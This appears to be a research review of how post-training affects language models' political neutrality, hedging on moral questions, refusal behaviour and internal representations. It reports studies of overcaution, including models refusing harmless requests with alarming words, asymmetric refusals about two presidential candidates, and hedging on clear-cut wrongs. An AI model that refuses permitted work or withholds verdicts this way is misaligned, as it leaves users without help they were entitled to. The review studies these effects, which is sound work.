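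The tuned version described the two organizations from the outside and listed what they work on. It called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic, then began summarizing the arguments on each side. Tam reports neutral, multi-perspective text for all 84 openings, based on reading the outputs rather than counting them with a scoring scheme. The category is broad enough to include both an encyclopedic description of Medicare for All and a reply that lists arguments and declines to choose. Only the second would be hedging, and only if the prompt had asked for a judgment.

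The set includes "Evolution by natural selection is", which could have shown whether the tuned model stays neutral even on settled questions. Giving several perspectives on whether evolution happened would count as that kind of neutrality, while explaining evolution in a formal tone would not. A researcher could distinguish the two by labeling the 84 replies by hand.

### What narrowed inside the model

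Tam also measured the models' internal states. In earlier work, a simple classifier had learned to tell Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets using the tuned model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) at layer 18 of 32. The classifier's weights define a direction, ω, and the partisan score of a text is

s = h · ω

where h is the model's activation vector for that text. In the tuned model, a positive score means that the text resembles Republican tweets and a negative score means that it resembles Democratic ones.

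Across the 84 openings, the base model's scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253 and the tuned model's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

Tam acknowledges that the direction was learned from the tuned model and that the base model may represent party differences along a different one. The base model's scores therefore can't be read as left or right. They show that its states vary more along this direction, but measuring how much of that variation is partisan would require a classifier trained on the base model.

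The chat format is another possible cause of the narrowing. The tuned model often restated the opening before answering it, as it would in a chat. If each opening was placed inside a chat template and the measurement was taken at the template's last token, all 84 measurements came from the same token in similar contexts, which would cause some narrowing by itself. Running the base model with the same template would show how much.

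The second internal result concerns features, recurring patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations. The autoencoder had 32,768 features and used 64 at a time. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and identified five with recognizable political content, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy for progressive laws. They were active on some of the 84 openings in the base model, but all five were at zero on every opening in the tuned model.

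Many kinds of features stopped activating after tuning, not only the five political ones. The base model used 706 different features across the openings, and the tuned model used only 244. The five had also not been very active or very specific before tuning. The feature for attacks on Biden responded to the Heritage Foundation opening, and the one for social justice responded to six openings, including three about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

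Intervening on the political features gives better evidence about what they do. Tam added individual features to the activations while each model was writing. When the anti-Biden feature was added, the base model called federal diversity programs a joke, while the tuned model still wrote a balanced description. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place and cut its connection to the output.

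"Cut" may be too strong, because pushing the same tuned model along the whole partisan direction reversed some of its stances in the earlier work. "Weakened" fits both results. When a model hedges, its neutral reply does not show that it lacks the representations needed for a one-sided one. But a partisan direction is not the same as an opinion, since a model needs such a direction just to recognize which side wrote a tweet.

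### Does the steak answer show hedging beyond politics?

One of the everyday openings was "The best way to cook a steak is". The base model recommended searing the steak and finishing it in the oven. The tuned model called it "a matter of personal preference" and listed several methods. Tam treats the opening as a control and describes the two outputs as similar practical advice. Their content is similar, but they differ under a hedging score because only the base model names a best way.

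The tuned model used the same opening phrase again when the anti-Biden feature was added, so the phrase was not a one-time accident. This doesn't necessarily mean that tuning taught the model to hedge about everything, since people do disagree about steak and "it depends on your taste" is a fair answer. The format also matters, because a fresh reply leaves more room for a list than the end of an unfinished sentence does.

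One feature, which Tam interprets as formal discourse with numbered points and citations, contributed more than any other to the tuned model's partisan score on 83 of the 84 openings, all except the one about steak. Post-training seems to have given this model a formal, structured style that it uses far outside politics. That style makes it easy to list perspectives, but it can also deliver a verdict, as in "Beating a child for spilling milk is wrong for three reasons."

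### Base models in the center, tuned models on the left

Forced-choice surveys seem to show the opposite of neutrality. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed models on the same scale as American voters, using policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. A later revision covers 43 models, some from 2026. The researchers also tested three matched pairs, asking every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and keeping each model's most common answer.

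On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06, and the three tuned models were close, at around −2.75. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 7B were near the center, and tuning moved them left by 2.9 and 3.4 points. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, and tuning moved it only 1.0 point further left. Shifts on the 2024 questions were similar, at 1.6 to 3.0 points. The researchers conclude that the alignment step introduces the partisan pattern or greatly amplifies it.

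*Hidden Persuaders*, an older study by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), found a difference in the same direction. It had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Qwen1.5 72B chose Biden every time, while their base versions chose him 85, 47 and 100 times. In free text about the two candidates' policies, the base models also favored Biden less than the tuned versions did, as measured by how positive their wording was.

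A base model that scores in the center of a political survey should not count as moderate without more evidence, because very different patterns of answers can produce the same score. The table shows four invented models answering a survey in which "support" is the conservative answer to half of the questions.

| Invented model | Conservative answers | Position | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
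| Answers at random | About 50% | Center | Its answers change from run to run |
| Always picks the first option | 50% when both orders count equally | Center | Its answers reverse with the order |
| Always says "support" | 50% | Center | It supports a proposal and its opposite |
| Holds firm views, half of them conservative | 50% | Center | It supports a proposal and opposes the reverse |

Existing studies show these problems. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded Mistral Nemo because its base version always chose whichever option came first. In the election test, base Llama voted for Trump 15 times, each time when Trump was listed first, and Mixtral's 47 to 53 split is close to what random choice would produce. In the study by Haller and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B looked undecided, but it had mostly failed to use the information in its prompt.

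The three base models in the survey comparison gave the same most common answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so position can't explain most of those answers. This test wouldn't detect a preference for the word "support", though, because such a preference doesn't depend on order. Qwen's base version gave the conservative answer to 46% of the 2022 questions, close to an even split, and its tuned version did so for 20%. Base Llama gave the conservative answer to 26%, which is harder to explain as indifference and suggests that some of the liberal lean came from pretraining.

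Keeping only the most common answer also hides how consistent a model's answers are. A model that outputs "support" in six runs out of ten gets the same score as one that outputs it in all ten. Reporting the share of runs that produced each answer would help separate weak preferences from firm ones.

### How the same model can look partisan and neutral

The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced text for Tam, but on the voter survey it scored on the Democratic side, as did every other model placed on that scale. These results are compatible because the survey asked the model to pretend to be an American voter and answer in one word, which ruled out a balanced answer.

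Tam goes further and suggests that the left lean may be an artifact of forced choice. Free-text results from Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that forced choice isn't the full explanation. They gave five newer models real political questions that users had asked ChatGPT, and had three judge models label each reply as conservative, liberal or neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was neutral in 79.6% of its replies, liberal in 17.6% and conservative in 2.8%, so about 86% of the replies that took a side were liberal. A forced-choice survey would show this lean but miss how often the model stays neutral, and the overall neutral rate wouldn't show the lean.

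These neutral rates don't measure hedging. Many people who ask about politics want information, and a plain account of how a law works is neutral without withholding anything. The judges also agreed only modestly with one another (an average kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The test included no base models, so it can't show what tuning changed.

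Refusals that each look neutral can together favor one side. Potter and colleagues found that tuned models refused 35.6% of requests to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 16.9% of the same requests about Trump's. They did not measure refusals in the base models, so the study lacks the comparison that would matter most for finding where the refusals come from.

The role in the prompt also had a large effect. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B gave a usable "support" or "oppose" on about 98% of the survey questions when Aldahoul and colleagues asked it to answer as a voter, and on 75% when they asked it to answer as a language model. For Phi 3.5 MoE, the figures were 89% and 30%. Qwen2.5 7B changed much less, from 98% to 90%. Llama stayed at 98% when the prompt dropped the instruction to pretend, so the lower rate came from addressing it as an AI.

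This fits the idea that a prompt can evoke an evasive character, since the weights were the same throughout. It doesn't show where the model learned that character. Giving the base version of Llama the same two roles would help. If it also stopped taking sides when given the role of a language model, pretraining text about chatbots would be a likely source. In the comparison of matched pairs, the base versions answered only the survey questions, without the altered roles.

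### What carries over to clear-cut moral cases

On contested policy, these results support the post-training hypothesis better than any of the moral studies do. Neutral labels became more common after tuning in three model families from three developers, and in one of those pairs, Llama 3.1 8B, free text also changed from one-sided to balanced. Doubts about the base models make the size of the effect uncertain, but no family became less neutral after tuning.

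These results do not show that tuned models also stay neutral about settled wrongs. Osman and colleagues suggest that the increase in neutral answers reflects developers' efforts to make models more politically neutral, and a developer could pursue that without wanting neutrality about cruelty. The political results would be the same whether a model learned to stay neutral only on politically disputed topics or on any question that sounds sensitive. In the first case, it would still condemn beating a child, but in the second, it would respond with a list of perspectives.

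The evidence is weak and mixed. The formal style appeared on almost every opening, which shows that some effects of tuning reach well beyond politics. But in the study of politicians' posts, summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna's consistent stances include opposition to attacks on civilians and to political violence, so this tuned model takes sides on some nearly settled matters even when a politician raises them. These summaries cover only posts on which the model was consistent, and they leave out any similar posts to which it gave a neutral answer.

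Researchers could use the posts for a better test. People could rate which posts concern conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as killing unarmed protesters, and researchers could compare neutral answers on those posts with answers on tax policy. They could then describe the same killing without mentioning parties, countries or politicians. If a tuned model is neutral only about the political version, it is reacting to the political setting. If it is neutral about both versions and its base model is not, the habit of neutrality has spread to conduct that almost everyone condemns.

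## Tracing the change to a training stage or to training data

A matched pair can show that post-training made a model hedge more, but not which stage or dataset was responsible. Researchers have used three designs to investigate this.

| Design | What stays the same | What varies | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every checkpoint | The model and its recipe | How far training has gone | When the behavior appeared |
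| Training one base model on different data | The base model | The dataset | Whether the choice of data matters |
| Swapping data between base models | The models and datasets in the study | Which model gets which data | Whether tuned models resemble each other more by base model or by data |

Testing checkpoints shows when a change happened but not why, since a single stage can introduce new data, a new training objective and a chat template all at once. Training models on different data gives better evidence about the cause, although two datasets usually differ in many ways.

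### One base model, two instruction datasets

Bhatia and colleagues combined the first two designs. They fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on either WildChat or Alpaca, and tested checkpoints during training. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic.

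They describe changes in the averages with two measures:

- Drift magnitude is the average at the end of a training stage minus the average at its start. A neutral share that goes from 0.20 to 0.50 has a drift magnitude of 0.30.
- Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A low number means that the change came early.

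Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training took about 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, so most of the change had happened by about the first checkpoint. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the share of supporting replies by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same contrast between the datasets, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

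The models seem to have copied the stances in their training data. Among WildChat conversations similar to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the similar Alpaca examples supported the topic. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations the researchers examined, 62% read like refusals by GPT-3.5 and the rest were balanced, so apparent refusals made up roughly 45% of the relevant WildChat conversations. Instruction-tuning a model on such conversations may also teach it to evade questions as the older GPT-3.5 did.

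The neutral category mixes refusals with balanced answers, so the 0.38 is not a hedging rate. The category may also include base-model text that didn't address the question, which would make the increase look smaller than it was. The 256-token limit could make the increase look larger by cutting off a tuned model's reply before its verdict.

The experiment also used only questions that GPT-4o judged to have multiple perspectives, so it can't show whether neutrality spread to clear-cut cases. It can't show which property of WildChat mattered either, because WildChat has more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca and covers different subjects. Removing the refusals from WildChat and repeating the training would test whether they were responsible, which is the most likely explanation.

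### What preference optimization changed

The researchers then trained the SFT models further on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using the algorithms PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method commonly used for RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a reference copy of the model, and it largely stops adjusting the model once the chosen reply is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin.

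Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization causes little or no drift, but their results suggest more. With UltraFeedback, the neutral share fell by 0.05 to 0.24 in all nine combinations of three algorithms and three topics. The largest fall, on climate change, was more than half the size of the increase that SFT had produced on immigration. These falls also count against the idea that preference optimization teaches hedging.

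Most of the changes are small, which could be due to the algorithms or the data. In the standard datasets, the chosen and rejected replies usually take the same stance and differ in style, such as length or tone, so they provide little training signal for changing a model's stance. To test this, the researchers had a Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting replies as chosen in one experiment and the opposing replies as chosen in another. The table shows the change in Llama-3-3B's neutral share on abortion, starting from the version trained on WildChat.

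| Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Synthetic, supporting reply chosen | +0.01 | −0.86 | −0.40 |
| Synthetic, opposing reply chosen | 0.00 | −0.85 | +0.05 |

Different preference data changed the result, at least with DPO. The neutral share on abortion fell by 0.86, so it must have been at least 0.86 beforehand. The model almost never took a side before DPO, and afterward it nearly always took the side the data favored. PPO had almost no effect because it penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT version, and a smaller penalty allowed more change.

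SFT therefore determined how neutral the model was in these experiments, but later training could remove that neutrality. The synthetic pairs always contrasted two committed replies, so the study didn't test a choice between a hedge and a verdict. OpenAI's labelers may have faced that kind of choice when following instructions to reward humility.

### Swapping instruction data between base models

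Itzhak and colleagues used the third design to study 32 cognitive biases. They swapped instruction data between OLMo-7B and T5-11B, using Tulu 2, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, a dataset of academic tasks. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

Each bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, one of which has an addition that might bias the answer. In the anchoring test, for instance, the addition is a question about whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% to some purpose, placed before the question of how much it would allocate. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means the addition had no systematic effect.

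The random seed affected bias scores somewhat, and they varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the developers' original tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, though the less compute-intensive training method could explain some of the difference.

The researchers then treated each tuned model's 32 scores as a profile and checked whether the profiles grouped better by base model or by instruction data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

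Pretraining was therefore the larger of the two influences, as the researchers conclude, but a score of 0.104 is low, and the groups overlap heavily. When they used scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, the figures were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both better than chance. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the "pretraining" effect in the main experiment includes more than differences in training text.

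### Does this contradict the omission-bias result?

Cheung, Maier and Lieder found omission bias in the chat version of Llama 3.1 but not in its pretrained version, and attributed it to chat tuning. Another study grouped tuned models and found that pretraining was the main source of bias. These findings can both be true, because Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after tuning, while the grouping analysis compared tuned models with one another. If every tuning dataset shifts every model in the same direction, the grouping analysis can't detect the shift.

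Invented no-verdict rates on clear-cut scenarios make the problem easier to see.

| | Before tuning | After dataset 1 | After dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 2% | 40% | 42% |
| Base model B | 6% | 52% | 54% |

Tuning raised hedging by 38 to 48 points in all four models. Among the tuned models, hedging differs by 12 points depending on the base model and by only 2 depending on the dataset. A researcher who looked only at the tuned models would miss the increase from tuning and call pretraining the main source of hedging.

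The cross-tuning study contains an example of such a shared change. Belief bias on logically invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5 after each model's original fine-tuning.

The biases and models differ too. Itzhak and colleagues describe biases that include stereotyping, loss aversion and status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Status quo bias is related to omission bias, but a pattern across 32 biases is weak evidence about any single one. They swapped only instruction data, whereas Meta's chat model had also gone through preference optimization. Both findings could be correct if omission bias was already latent in the pretrained Llama.

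### Reward models inherit preferences from their base models

Pretraining can also influence preference optimization, because developers usually build the reward model for RLHF from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

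Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and the Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version ranked "Love" highest. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, both after instruction tuning and after pretraining alone.

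They then trained their own reward models from tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed open. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen.

The standard mathematics of RLHF shows how the starting model and the reward combine. In the ideal case, training produces

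π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_start and π_new are the probabilities of reply y to prompt x before and after training, r is the reward, β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The same reward can produce very different amounts of hedging, depending on how often the model hedged before training. Suppose the extra reward for hedging multiplies the odds of a hedge rather than a verdict by 7. A model that starts out hedging 5% of the time (odds of 1 to 19) ends up hedging 27% of the time (7 to 19), while one that starts at 20% ends up at 64%.

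This calculation assumes that both models get the same reward. The inherited preferences suggest that they often would not, so the starting model can affect the outcome in two ways, through its own probabilities and through the reward model built from it. Christian and colleagues did not measure hedging, and one-word answers are too short to contain a hedge. But researchers could use the same method to study hedging by training reward models from several base models on one preference dataset, then comparing how each scores a hedge and a verdict about the beaten child.

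### How the wording of refusals affects harmless requests

The clearest evidence that a small feature of post-training data can generalize too broadly comes from refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. They varied only the form of the safe replies across experiments.

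A typical safe reply combines a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. The researchers removed either the stock phrase or the explanation, or moved the stock phrase. They then tested the models on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" Partial refusals and overly cautious replies did not count as full answers.

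| Form of the safe replies in training | Harmless requests answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests answered, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 40% | 52% |
| Stock refusal only | 46% | 55% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 56% | 60% |
| Explanation only, in general terms | 63% | 75% |
| Explanation only, as originally written | 65% | 76% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested act | 75% | 84% |

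Llama answered 65% of harmless requests when trained without the stock phrase, up from 40% with it. Leaving out the phrase made the models only slightly less safe. On two sets of plainly harmful requests, models trained on explanations alone complied with 2% to 6%, compared with 0% to 2% for those trained on a stock refusal followed by an explanation.

The refusing words were only part of the problem. When the researchers began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered 45% of the harmless requests. Replacing the single stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised the share it answered from 40% to 55%. A fixed opening seems to help a model associate alarming words with a standard response, whatever the request means.

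Another experiment supports this explanation, though less strongly. The researchers added the stock refusal to a training reply only if the request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, down from 88%, while its results for requests containing "kill", "steal" or "drug" hardly changed. The model answered fewer "money" requests whichever word the researchers chose, so those results are less clear.

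The same pattern appeared without any fine-tuning when base models were given safety examples in their prompts. Llama answered 83% of the harmless requests when the examples contained only explanations, compared with 59% when they also contained stock refusals. The form of the examples alone can therefore make a base model overcautious.

A phrase such as "This is a complex and sensitive issue" could work like a stock refusal. If a developer's training examples begin every answer about abortion or euthanasia that way, a model might learn to use the phrase whenever a question mentions death or violence, even in clear-cut cases. This is a prediction, because Kim and Kim tested requests for help, not moral judgments.

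### Training on human indecision

One fine-tuning study, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, did measure how often models decline to decide. Its data came from 132 people who chose between pairs of patients and could opt to flip a coin instead. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's other ten. The models never chose the coin before this training but often chose it afterward.

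Training was more successful at getting the models to flip a coin than at getting them to do so in the same cases as people. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

These percentages may understate how well the models did. If people flip a coin in a quarter of their decisions, a model that flips at random will make 75% of its flips in cases where people made a choice, so the 60% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people flipped. The models also had no information about whose decision they were predicting, and people may differ on which cases are hard to decide. The best model, Qwen3 14B, predicted 65.8% of decisions correctly. A decision tree and a small neural network that the researchers fitted to the same data reached 64.4% and 66.6%,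 which suggests that the patients' details don't allow much better predictions.

The study nevertheless shows that a few thousand examples can raise indecision from zero. It doesn't trace indecision to pretraining, because its "base models" are the models before this fine-tuning and may already have been tuned as assistants. Indecision was also a listed option, so the study can't show whether the models would hedge more in free text.

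### Moral representations before and after post-training

Changes in a model's answers don't show whether training altered what the model recognizes or only what it writes. To study what it recognizes, researchers can record its activations while it reads. They average the activations for texts of one kind, such as moral stories, and subtract the average for comparable texts of another kind. The result is a direction, like the partisan one in Tam's study, along which texts of the first kind tend to score higher. Researchers compare directions from two checkpoints using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

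*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used this method to find directions for the five moral foundations. The researchers tested each direction by checking whether Reddit posts that people had labeled with that foundation scored higher along it than a comparison group did. The labeled posts scored higher in all seven base models, from four families, but the gaps were only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

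Tuning increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also pushed the models' activations along each direction and measured how much their answers to a moral questionnaire changed. After tuning, the effect of the same relative push was larger in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, but two to four times smaller in the Qwen models. Post-training can evidently strengthen or weaken the effect of a moral representation on a model's answers.

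*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed these changes through 25 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The paper used moral and neutral texts from three datasets to calculate one direction per dataset, and it calls the space defined by these three directions the moral subspace.

| Point in training | What happened to the moral subspace |
|---|---|
| Step 1,000 of pretraining | Cosine of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining |
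| End of pretraining | Cosine of 0.999 |
| After SFT | Cosine of 0.757 with the base model's version, a rotation of about 40 degrees |
| After DPO | No further change |
| During reinforcement learning | Cosine between 0.757 and 0.759 |

A simple classifier could tell moral from neutral text perfectly at every checkpoint. Olmo 3 therefore learned to recognize moral content very early, and SFT reoriented that representation without erasing it.

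Refusal, by contrast, developed mostly in post-training. The study calculated a refusal direction from the difference between requests that the model refused and requests that it answered. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the tuned model's. That is about twice the chance threshold of 0.070, so pretraining had produced a weak precursor. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so the precursor was not gradually turning into the final version.

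This seems at odds with Kissane and colleagues, who found signs that the Qwen and Gemma base models already have a refusal mechanism. The model families may differ. A base model may also refuse by continuing a story about a polite assistant, while a tuned model produces similar words in another way. Format may explain some of the difference too, because the study located the tuned model's refusal decision at a chat template marker that has no established meaning for a base model.

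Bhatia and colleagues also found that SFT produced the main change in other models. But behavior can still change while the representation is stable. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Olmo 3's gap between acting and judging continued to grow during DPO and reinforcement learning, the same stages in which its moral subspace remained stable.

### Why a model may recognize a wrong and not say so

Recognizing that a text is about morality is easier than recognizing that an act is wrong. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained classifiers on base OLMo models to tell moral sentences from neutral ones on similar subjects. The classifiers averaged 94.2% accuracy on dilemmas that set two moral foundations against each other. The directions learned for these dilemmas lay partly between the directions for the two foundations and partly elsewhere.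 Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension in a dilemma rather than a finished judgment. But the classifiers had no labels for right and wrong, so they could not have detected a finished judgment even if the models had one.

A model that represents the beating as wrong might still not write that it is, because its next word depends on which parts of its internal state the later layers use. In a hypothetical example, the choice between opening with "Yes" and opening with "This is a sensitive subject" depends on a sum of contributions. The signal for wrongness has a strength of 10, but its direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the direction that favors "Yes", so it contributes 1 point to "Yes". The signal for sensitive subjects has a strength of 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that favors the hedge, so it contributes 4 points to the hedge. The model therefore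 hedges even though its wrongness signal is stronger.

Something similar may happen with refusals in Olmo 3. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite judgments and copied parts of the model's internal state from one request to the other. Copying only the 16 main moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of the model's other moral information. With so few pairs, a statistical comparison of the two effects was inconclusive, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

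In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions at a comparable layer reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Its refusals seem to depend on much the same moral information as its judgments.

### From refusing requests to hedging on judgments

Much of the best evidence about post-training concerns refusals, so it matters whether a model that learns to refuse also learns to hedge. Training on WildChat's refusal-style replies made models more neutral about contested values, which is some support for a connection. But these models may have learned to refuse opinion questions from examples of such refusals in the data, so the result doesn't show that training models to refuse harmful requests would have the same effect.

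The internal evidence differs between model families. At the point where Olmo 3 begins its reply, the direction for refusing a request and the direction for disapproving of an act have a cosine of 0.10, well within the range expected by chance there. Interfering with refusal lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments only slightly, from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1, the cosine is similar, at 0.08, but interfering with refusal lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%. Training a model to refuse more might therefore affect moral judgments in Llama but not in Olmo 3, although a loss of accuracy does not show an increase in hedging.

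Researchers could test the connection directly by asking Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models about clear-cut moral scenarios. The models share a base and a set of requests, so apart from random variation between runs, any difference in their no-verdict rates would come from the form of the safety replies. If stock refusals make a model react to alarming words, it should give fewer verdicts on the beaten child than on a lifeguard who abandons a post, though both cases are clear-cut. It should also give fewer verdicts when a question uses "beat" harmlessly, such as whether it was wrong to beat a friend at chess.

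The explanations in the safety data could have the opposite effect on judgments. One of them begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal and can result in serious consequences", which is close to a verdict. A model trained only on such explanations might become more willing to condemn wrongdoing while still declining to help with it. If so, the effect of safety training on hedging would depend on whether developers taught the model to explain what is wrong or only to say that it can't help.

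Researchers could also look for a hedging direction in the model's activations by averaging the activations just before hedged replies and subtracting the average just before verdicts on the same scenarios. They could then compare this direction with the refusal direction at each checkpoint. They would need to check the cosine between the two against that of unrelated directions, which can reach 0.4 because Olmo 3's activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions at the point where a reply begins. If the cosine were well above 0.4 and both directions appeared at the same stage, hedging and refusal would probably share a mechanism. If the hedging direction already existed in the base model and the refusal direction did not, refusal training would be an unlikely source of the hedging.
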